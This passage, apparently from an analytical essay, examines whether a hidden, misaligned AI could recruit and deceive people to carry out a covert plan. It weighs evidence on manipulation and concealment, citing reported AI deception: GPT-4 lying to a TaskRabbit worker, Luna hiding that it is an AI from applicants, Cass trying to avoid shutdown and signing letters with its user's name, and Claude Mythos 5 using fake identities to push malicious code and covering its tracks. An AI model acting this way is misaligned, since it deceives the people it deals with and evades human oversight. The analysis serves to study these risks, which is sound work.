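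Airport cameras recorded the killing, and police arrested both women within three days. Within a week, police had named four North Korean suspects, and on 24 February, eleven days after the attack, the authorities announced that they had found the nerve agent VX on Kim's face, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea* (2017) reports. The four men had left the country on the morning of the killing. North Korea denies involvement.

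Deceiving the participants and hiding the act are therefore separate tasks, and this plot required only the deception. The prank story had to last until the women touched Kim's face. After that, exposure could embarrass the organisers but couldn't save him. Premise 4 depends mainly on how much of a plan is left to carry out when somebody works it out, and in this case nothing was left.

An AI that used people in this way early in a long covert phase would be in a much weaker position. It would still have most of its plan to carry out, and the police would have two frightened helpers with strong reasons to talk. In Kuala Lumpur, investigators had Siti Aisyah's text messages and a record of calls from one of the suspects. The suspects could also leave by plane, but an AI on a laboratory's computers would have no similar escape unless it had already copied itself somewhere else.

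### People who fit the categories badly

An echoborg is a person who speaks an AI's words. The social psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie coined the term in 2014 at the London School of Economics, where they had the chatbot Cleverbot supply one side of a face-to-face conversation. Their assistant heard each line and repeated it aloud a moment later.

*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes three experiments in which some participants talked to an echoborg, a person who speaks a chatbot's words. In the first, participants knew that one of their conversation partners was a chatbot and had to identify it. Having a person speak its words did not help the chatbot pass as human, though participants rated it as more human-like. In the second, participants had to decide whether their partner was relaying a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot, and those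 who met an echoborg were more likely to suspect pretence than those who used a text screen. In the third, nobody told participants about a chatbot, and the vast majority of those who met the echoborg noticed nothing robotic.

Cleverbot was a weak chatbot by 2026 standards, yet a human face was enough to hide it from people who had no warning. But the conversations were harmless and gave the participants little reason to check.

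The speaker in such an arrangement knows that an AI is involved and hears every word, yet may have no idea what the conversation is meant to achieve. She could reveal a great deal afterwards, but stopping in time is harder because she learns each sentence only as she is about to say it. The listener does not know that an AI is involved, so one cooperative speaker could convince everyone she meets that they are dealing with a person. Corti and Gillespie supplied their own speakers, so their experiments don't show how easily an AI could find one.

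Suppose a legitimate shipping company uses an AI to choose suppliers, and a clerk places the orders it recommends. She knows who employs her, that the advice comes from an AI, and what the orders are for. She is right about their purpose, because the company needs the goods. If the AI is misaligned, its choice of supplier may also serve some other end, but nobody has told her a false story, and her manager believes the same thing she does.

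The categories assume that the employer has one purpose, which the helper either knows or doesn't. Here there are two purposes, and the clerk knows the honest one. She would see nothing odd to report and no moral reason to stop. An auditor might notice if the AI's choices cost the company money, but a recommendation that helped both the company and the hidden plan would pass that check too. This may be the safest way to hide a plan, although it limits the AI to acts the company would plausibly carry out anyway.

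A sincere supporter is harder still to classify, because her role depends on whether the AI has told her the truth about its goals. Suppose an AI tells her it wants to end a disease, and she agrees to rent a building for it in her own name. She is a knowing participant if that is its real aim, but an unwitting one if it is a pretext. She would honestly give the same account of herself in either case, so the police could not learn from interviewing her whether the AI had deceived her.

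Payment and fear would have little influence on her, so the things that stop a hired accomplice might not stop her. She could also refuse to believe evidence against the AI, especially from people she already regarded as its enemies. But she would see no reason to be ashamed of what she was doing, and people who believe in a cause tend to talk about it. If the plan depended on her silence, the AI would need a second story to explain why such a good project had to be kept secret.

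## Whether an AI can recruit people

The examples of the machinist, the clerk and the sincere supporter all assumed that these people were already willing to help. Premise 2 is that the AI can get people to do what its plan requires, so it matters how an AI would find such people, what it could offer them, and how much of this it can do without human backers.

The best-known test took place around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, had GPT-4 hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The job involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model told him it had a vision impairment.

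The log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the testers helped the model. They told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, which solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a phone number, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

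The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and sent him instructions. Six minutes later he had opened the account. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the model proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that line with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent him a screenshot, and he solved the puzzle. When another one appeared, he asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model came up with the lie itself. He sent a second answer and got five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired and the researcher ended the test.

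When GPT-4 recruited a TaskRabbit freelancer in a test, the testers supplied the money, the identity, the idea of hiring someone and one step of the reasoning. The model by itself wrote to the freelancer well enough that he did the work, most of it before he asked who the customer was. Boing Boing (2023) told readers that GPT-4 "will go to TaskRabbit and message a TaskRabbit freelancer", which makes it sound as if the model had thought of this itself. The result was useful in 2023, but it is weak evidence about current agents, which can use a browser without a researcher operating it for them.

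### Five ways to get help

An AI could try to get help from a stranger in the same ways a person can, by paying for one task, offering a regular job, building a friendship, making threats or appealing to a shared cause. It would need different things for each.

| Means | What the AI needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for one task | A little money and an account to pay from | The worker can ignore anything odd |
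| A regular job | Wages for months, and a legal employer | Staff see a lot and talk to each other |
| Friendship or loyalty | Time, and many conversations | Affection may not extend to errands |
| Threats | Information that the victim wants to keep secret | The victim may go to the police |
| A shared cause | A cause people already believe in, and a way to reach them | Supporters want to talk about it |

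In the locked room, the AI has no money or accounts and can reach only its operator. It has plenty of time with her, so it could more plausibly recruit her through friendship or a shared cause than through payment. Nearly all the evidence about AIs hiring strangers comes from systems with an internet connection.

### A marketplace where software can hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, launched in February 2026 and made it much easier for software to pay for a single task. Customers can post paid tasks on a web page, and software can post them through an API, which lets one program send instructions to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The site holds the fee until the customer approves the work. In December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles,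 though some presumably belong to people who signed up out of curiosity and never came back.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through programmatic channels, 52 by API and 47 by MCP. A person can also send a listing that way, so some of the 99 may not have come from an AI that had decided to hire somebody. But some accounts were almost certainly automated. One posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another told workers to send their results to an address that could be reached only from the poster's own computer, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make.

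Mehta and Deshkumar also separate automation from intent. They found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents doing things their users had not approved. They sorted the abusive listings into six kinds:

- scouting places or people and checking facts on the ground (12 listings, median pay $10);
- creating online accounts in bulk (8 listings, $13);
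- fake engagement on social media (5 listings, $1);
- signing up to financial sites through referral links (5 listings, $4);
- impersonating someone at work or in job interviews (4 listings, $60 an hour);
- helping to get around the one-time codes that protect accounts (1 listing, $60).

According to the study's summary, such services cost a median of $25 per worker. That figure covers all the listings, including honest ones but excluding two jokes priced at around a million dollars. Most kinds of abuse cost less.

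Calling some of these tasks "abuse" is also a stretch. Seven of the twelve scouting jobs came from an automated system that had people phone a public library to confirm details such as its opening hours. Another customer wanted someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar include them because the same method could gather information for a crime. That's true, but it's also true of asking a friend to check whether a shop is open. The six kinds add up to 35 listings, but a later part of the study gives a total of 51 abusive ones.

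People were already willing to do this sort of work for strangers before AI programs could hire them. The study cites earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring freelancers, involved similar abuse.

The more useful evidence for premise 2 is how many people applied for jobs whose listings looked suspicious. One customer who wanted people to open new email accounts and register them with a phone service got 87 applications. The request for help with one-time codes got 79. A listing from the customer who wanted an impersonator, and who asked for "discretion and confidentiality at all times" in a related post, got 72. Applying takes only a few clicks, and some of these people might have backed out, but a plan that needs one person requires only one applicant to follow through.

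How many people did any work is much less clear. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were at least partly filled. That can't be right, because by their own count 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. They seem to have confused listings with worker places, of which one listing can offer hundreds. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and customers had filled 295 of them, or 2.4%. Nine listings accounted for 194 of those 295 places. Another table in the study puts the rate at 0.8%, so even the corrected figure is uncertain.

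The 2% fill rate doesn't seem to have been caused by a shortage of workers, since the median listing had 29 applications. Customers accepted very few applicants, perhaps because many customers were only trying out a new site. Some may also have got work done without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. If this is common, the official count misses some completed tasks. One trial can't show how common it is, but 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" recorded no filled places.

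Workers also had no reliable way to find out who was hiring them. RentAHuman's field for customer type defaulted to "human", and it read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. An AI could therefore have passed as a person on the site without lying.

Simple screening would have caught much of the crude abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules for flagging listings, based on signs such as requests to move the conversation to another app, or for many places at a very low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, only one of which was harmless. This result somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and tested them on the same ones. None of the seven would have flagged a dull, polite request for a metal part.

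### How many of the customers are AIs

By contrast, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later analysed 779 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found the customer labelled as human in 676 (87%), as an agent or bot in 72 and as "other" in 31. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told the Spanish newspaper El País that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents" (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*).

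The two studies measured different things, so they don't establish that software's share fell from a third in February to under a tenth in May. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at the technical route by which a listing arrived, while YeckehZaare relied on labels from the users or the platform, which outsiders can't check. By its label, the February sample would have been 99% human. The labels may have improved since then, as at least some customers now carry the agent label, but the 87% figure doesn't show how many listings a program wrote.

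Both studies leave open the more important question of who chose the purpose. A person might tell an agent to get a photograph of a certain shop, and the agent might write the listing, choose the worker and check the picture. Liteplo's phrase and the agent label would both cover that arrangement, even though the purpose was the person's. The argument depends on an AI hiring someone for a purpose of its own, and neither study found a clear example of that.

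El País reported an example of the confusion. A worker in Budapest earned $70 for spending two hours in a square holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the customer was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site.

Physical action was part of 75% of the listings with the agent label, compared with 45% of those with the human label. But the 72 agent-labeled listings came from only 20 customer names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as something to test again rather than a finding.

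### Ten minutes in front of Porto City Hall

One customer on RentAHuman asked for someone to walk slowly in circles for ten minutes in the square in front of the city hall in Porto, Portugal. The worker had to be respectful, keep out of people's way and film the walk. The job paid €9, and the listing gave no reason for it. Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it.

The job could have been an art project, a test of the site, a way to get footage for training a robot, or a joke. We don't know whether the customer was a person or a program. The worker in Porto may have guessed at the purpose, but apparently didn't need to before taking the job.

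The prank show in Kuala Lumpur was an elaborate cover story, while the Porto customer gave no explanation. For an AI with something to hide, saying nothing has advantages over lying. The AI has no story to contradict later, the worker can assume whatever explanation seems most natural, and the police have less to disprove.

One completed job shows that an unexplained task can attract a worker, but not much more. Walking in circles is legal, public and obviously harmless, so the worker could judge the act without knowing its purpose. If the task were to collect a sealed package from a stranger, many people would want to know what was in it. We also don't know how many people read the Porto listing and decided that €9 wasn't enough to justify the embarrassment.

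The video also lets a customer check the work of someone who has no idea that it's important. Customers asked for photographs as proof in 37% of the listings that YeckehZaare studied and for video in 27%, so a worker wouldn't find it unusual to have to document a dull errand. The photographs would also be evidence if anyone investigated.

### An AI as the boss

Hiring someone for a regular job takes much more work than hiring someone for a €9 errand. Andon Labs, a startup that tests what AI agents do when they run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. According to the NBC News story *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* (reproduced by NBC News Clone), Luna wrote the job advertisements, got more than 100 applications and interviewed about 20 people by video call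 with its camera off. It hired two of them, or three according to Pirate Wires.

Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant asked why the camera was off, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face," according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. That is more honest than GPT-4's answer to the TaskRabbit worker, but an AI with a hidden plan could recruit many people just by not mentioning that it is an AI, since most people don't ask whether their interviewer is human.

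The painter Luna hired for the shop's mural didn't know at first that the customer was an AI, felt that the whole thing was "a bit like a scam", and confronted Luna. The painter avoids using AI on principle and found the discovery demoralising, but finished the job anyway, explaining to NBC News, "I am just a worker trying to do a job". So even people who strongly dislike AI don't always stop when they learn that one is behind a task. It probably helped that the task was to paint a smiling moon on a wall, and that a real company was behind it.

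Luna had a lot of help from Andon Labs, which provided $100,000, opened the bank account, approved large purchases and told Luna to hire someone in the first place. Andon Labs also signed the lease, which legally required a handwritten signature and a notary, although Luna claimed in an email to have signed it. The company is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains. Without such a backer, an AI would need a stolen identity or a human front before it could offer anyone a regular job. In Karnofsky's story, human allies serve as fronts by lending the AIs their names, and the shop is decent evidence that he was right to think an AI would want such allies.

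Andon Labs was also openly running an experiment and wanted Luna to succeed at hiring, unlike a laboratory guarding against a hidden plan.

Luna was better at hiring people than at managing them. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. An employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it failed to use a website's location menu correctly.

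A covert project that ran for months would need a much better manager than Luna. The manager would have to make sure that the right people turned up on the right day, and losing a rota could ruin the schedule. A superintelligence would presumably remember its own attendance policy, so Luna's mistakes are weak evidence of such a system's limits. They do suggest that current agents are better at attracting workers than at directing them.

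Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) describes the same hiring pattern there. Mona advertised for a barista, sorted through the CVs, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. It then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026) notes that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see Mona's strangest purchases. If an AI like this ordered one odd component for a secret purpose, the staff might dismiss it as another mistake, but they might equally put it on display.

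### Help without pay

Friendship and loyalty cost an AI no money. The clearest example is the campaign to keep GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model whose users protested when OpenAI took it away in 2025. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, so the users did get something done on the model's behalf. Their reaction surprised several OpenAI researchers, according to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*

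In this case, people offered help that the AI had not asked for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI that tried to recruit people could do far better. Perhaps it could, but these users also wanted the model back for themselves, and a request to post a parcel and tell nobody would require much more loyalty. Part of the model's appeal may have been that it made no requests of them, and an AI that started asking for favours could lose that appeal.

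An AI agent called Cass asked people for help. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators gave Cass email, social media, a payment card and about two weeks. Cass set up an online shop selling mugs with a programmer's joke on them. The team then told it that they would switch it off and wipe its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass pitched the mugs to the Science Museum in London and wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be gone by the deadline, but nobody bought one.

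Time probably explains the difference between the two cases better than whether the AI sought help. GPT-4o's users had been talking to it for months, whereas the editor had a single email from a stranger who wanted to sell a mug. An AI that hoped to get help through friendship would have to start building it long before it needed the help. A system that can wait could do this, but the time required rules out Yudkowsky's one-week plan unless somebody is already attached to the AI when the week begins.

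Cass had a simpler way around its lack of an identity, which was to use its user's. When Fry's team asked it to report a pothole, it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name. Someone who received such a letter would have every reason to trust it. If an AI wanted to recruit a third person, a message that appeared to come from a colleague or relative could be more persuasive than any payment.

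Agents with access to private messages might also find secrets they could use for blackmail. In the Cass experiment, though, a person manipulated the agent. Fry joined a group chat as an engineer called George and claimed that the agent's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website, although the team had told it not to share anything sensitive with George. Every stranger an AI deals with has a chance to manipulate it in the same way. A superintelligence would surely be harder to fool, but a plan run by something closer to today's agents could fail because a helper got it to reveal its secrets.

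### Strangers who commit crimes by message

The paid tasks and shop jobs were mostly legal, but a hidden plan might need someone to do something illegal. Human employers have already arranged crimes from a distance with little more than a phone. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The young British man who organised the attack had dealt with Russia's Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation, over the messaging app Telegram, and he found others to carry it out. In October 2025, a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

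Wagner didn't need any of its own people in London, and it had to find only the first recruit itself. An AI could send the same kind of messages, and could pretend to be an organisation like Wagner if that would appeal to the recruit. The recruit would then know about the crime but believe they were working for a human.

Payment and a shared cause can also work together in such a case, because someone who sympathises with the employer may accept less money and more risk than a stranger on a gig website would. But only some people would do this, and an employer who has to approach many people to find one gives each of them something to report. The Porto customer didn't face this risk, because there was nothing to report except that somebody wanted a video of a person walking in circles.

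The police caught the London arsonists, but only after the fire. Court cases like this one show that some people will commit a serious crime for someone they know only online, so an AI's lack of a body or a face would not by itself prevent it from recruiting them. But these cases are a poor guide to how often remote recruitment works, because they leave out the people who refused and the plots that police stopped early or never solved.

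## Whether an AI can deceive and persuade people

Unlike the walk in Porto, many tasks in a hidden plan would need an explanation that satisfies the person doing them. Premise 3, that helpers need not know what their acts are for, therefore depends partly on how well an AI can mislead people and how long they stay misled.

### Lies, half-truths, arguments and steering

Suppose an AI wants the machinist to make the part for the machine that will hurt people. It could falsely tell him that the part is for a water pump. It could also lead him to conclude this himself by telling him true things, such as that the part would fit a common pump and that the customer has bought pumps before.

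An AI that wanted a workshop owner to accept an order could persuade him openly, by arguing that the pay is good and that his workshop is quiet this month. He would then know that the customer wanted him to say yes. The AI could also steer him covertly. If he already used it as a business assistant and asked which of six orders to accept, it could put this one at the top and describe the other five a little less warmly, without him knowing that it had a preference.

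*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) separates persuasion from manipulation by how open the influence is. Persuasion guides people transparently with arguments, while manipulation covertly serves a hidden objective, often by exploiting a person's biases or emotional weak points. An AI could combine them by arguing openly for an act while hiding why it wants the act. This would suit a hidden plan, because the person would notice the attempt to persuade him, think he understood it and look no further.

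These methods also leave different evidence. The machinist could expose the lie about the pump by phoning the customer's supposed factory. If every statement was true, the police would find no lies. Covert steering might show up as a pattern across hundreds of recommendations, but probably not in any single one.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, and a researcher can count an average shift of a few points on a 100-point scale as a success. A hidden plan, however, depends on what people do. A machinist, for example, might have to make the right part, send it to the right address and not mention it to anyone who might become suspicious. An argument that half convinces him could change his answer in a survey without getting him to make the part. Pressing him harder could also backfire by making him wonder why the customer is so keen.

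On the other hand, the machinist has no settled view about pump parts, and he makes things for strangers every day. Changing his mind about immigration would probably be harder than getting him to accept an ordinary order. Experiments on opinions can therefore make it look easier or harder than it is to get people to do things for an AI, and they are most informative about tasks that a person would at first refuse.

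### Arguing with debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

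One group of persuaders was made up of 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

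Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

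So the AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it could supply, rather than from any special insight into people. A short email to the machinist about a metal part can't fit 37 claims, so a current AI may be no more persuasive there than a skilled human fraudster. An operator who asks a boxed AI for a detailed technical answer lets it make far more claims. These participants, unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, had not set out to refuse.

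The last experiment measured what people did, by letting them donate any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, and about 21 pence more after talking to an AI, than after an unrelated chat. The money was real, but giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is easy and admirable, and gives nobody a reason for suspicion.

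The AI's effect on opinions had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months after the first, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. A plan that needs a person for only one errand this week could be finished before the persuasion wears off. The human allies Karnofsky describes would have to stay loyal for much longer, so the AIs would have to keep persuading them, and each conversation would give the allies another chance to notice something wrong.

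### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Covert persuasion achieved much less in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After the first four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these users into three groups:

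- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when a related subject came up.
- Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued with them about basic income.

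Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued. The margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could have been zero. A combined score from three questions did shift slightly, by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved support by 21 points and the combined score by 0.36 standard deviations.

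The chatbot found an occasion to raise basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. When the subject came up, the chatbot usually devoted around 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the weaker effect, because the estimated effect on people the message reached was still only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation.

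Timing also made the comparison somewhat unfair. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had had a suitable conversation within the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group. It was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

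The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot would struggle to change many people's politics by dropping remarks into conversations about other things. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could get one person to do one task, because that conversation can be about the task from the start, as when a customer emails a machinist about a part or the operator of a boxed AI asks it about a problem she wants solved. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to this situation, paying people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to present social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, about five times the effect of the remarks about basic income. The topics differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

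The 21-point result came from a sustained argument and the 1-point result from a rare aside, so the contrast doesn't show that honesty persuades people better than deceit. People in the open conversation could tell that the AI was arguing with them, but the result didn't depend on the AI having an honest reason for the side it took. An AI with a hidden plan could also use sustained arguments, as long as it had a plausible reason for making them.

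The covert group grew slightly more suspicious. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did, and they were a little less willing to keep using it. Their trust in it and their actual use hardly changed. A company could accept effects this small, but for a hidden plan it also matters how the suspicion was distributed, which the average doesn't show. Nearly everyone may have been faintly uneasy, or most people may have noticed nothing while a few were sure that something was going on. If those few complained, that could be enough to start an investigation.

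### Assistants with a secret aim

Getting people to choose something is closer to what a hidden plan would need than getting them to change a survey answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick an e-book to receive after the experiment. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and told only one of the five groups that it would see promoted books. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot, with different instructions for each group.

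| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

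The last column shows the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books without hiding it beat that rate by about 41 percentage points, and the one that concealed its aim beat it by about 21. Concealment therefore roughly halved the chatbot's influence, but 85% of participants in the concealed group reported no bias of any kind. An AI that could try many people would probably accept that trade-off, though it might not suit one that needed a particular person to make a particular choice.

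Participants who were warned that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose them more than half the time. The rate without the warning was 61.2%, and the drop was too small to rule out chance. The operator of a contained AI would presumably have a similar warning, but it wouldn't help her identify which of the AI's suggestions to reject.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for a dollar, and roughly a third kept it. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others, and the participants had lost very little. A machinist who learned what his part was for would have much better reason to change his mind.

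Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and an AI assistant to talk them over with. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, and in 28% when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, so the gap may be smaller.) For emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%.

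A third version of the assistant could draw on established manipulation tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. It steered people into harmful choices no more often than the version that had only a hidden aim. But in the financial scenarios, 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the simpler version. The groups were small and the money was imaginary, but the result fits the bookshop experiment, in which the chatbot that pushed harder also gave itself away more often.

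An AI that can manipulate people in one area may not be able to do so in another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared a control condition with AIs instructed to manipulate people in scenarios about finance, public policy and health. The AIs clearly affected what people did with money in the finance scenarios, but had no detectable effect on it in the other two. Within finance, they changed people's beliefs more than their behaviour, whereas an AI using people to carry out a plan would mainly need to influence their behaviour.

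### Spotting a lie or a machine

People are poor at recognising even outright lies. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about two hundred reports and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The people judging were mostly watching or listening to human strangers, and had no way to check what they heard.

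False claims seem to be no easier to spot in text from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the claims that persuaders made in their experiments and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' answers were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the claims, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with changed opinions and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

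These results understate the chance that a cover story will be discovered, because the participants had only a few minutes and a chat window. Outside the laboratory, people often learn of a lie later from someone else, as some money mules do from their bank. A helper's ability to detect a lie from the text may therefore matter less than how much time the helper has and whether they talk to anyone better informed.

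An AI may also need to hide that it is an AI. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested this in 2025 by having judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. The best models are now well ahead of GPT-4.5. The judges were also trying to spot a machine, while people answering a job advertisement usually aren't. As in the echoborg experiments, people who haven't been warned are probably easier to fool.

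An AI could become less persuasive by passing as a person, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write short, slow messages, participants rated it as more human, but it lost its advantage over the debaters. An AI posing as an ordinary customer would have to write like one and leave out the many facts that made their AI so persuasive.

An AI would often not need to hide that it was an AI, unless it was supposed to be in a sealed room. Luna's painter finished the mural after learning the truth, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

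### Fake accounts on a real software project

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person whom nobody had asked it to contact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

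In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, had to approve it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

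The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who also suspected it opened it in an isolated environment built for examining suspicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It was not monitoring the exercise itself as it ran. Staff discovered the unsanctioned behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They shut down every run within an hour.

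Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts misrepresented who was speaking and made one interested party look like several independent ones. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The institute had not told it to avoid deception because it assumed that a model with alignment training would not need the instruction.

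Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task the testers had set, not carrying out a hidden plan of the kind the argument describes. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the incident shows that a current model can start deceiving outsiders to achieve a goal without a person suggesting it, and a system with a worse goal could do the same.

The attempt also failed, probably partly because of the choice of target. Maintainers of public software expect strangers to send them bad code, and reviewing it is part of their job. The machinist has no such routine for checking drawings of metal parts. UK AISI did not find the outcome very reassuring. It wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

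### What the replays found

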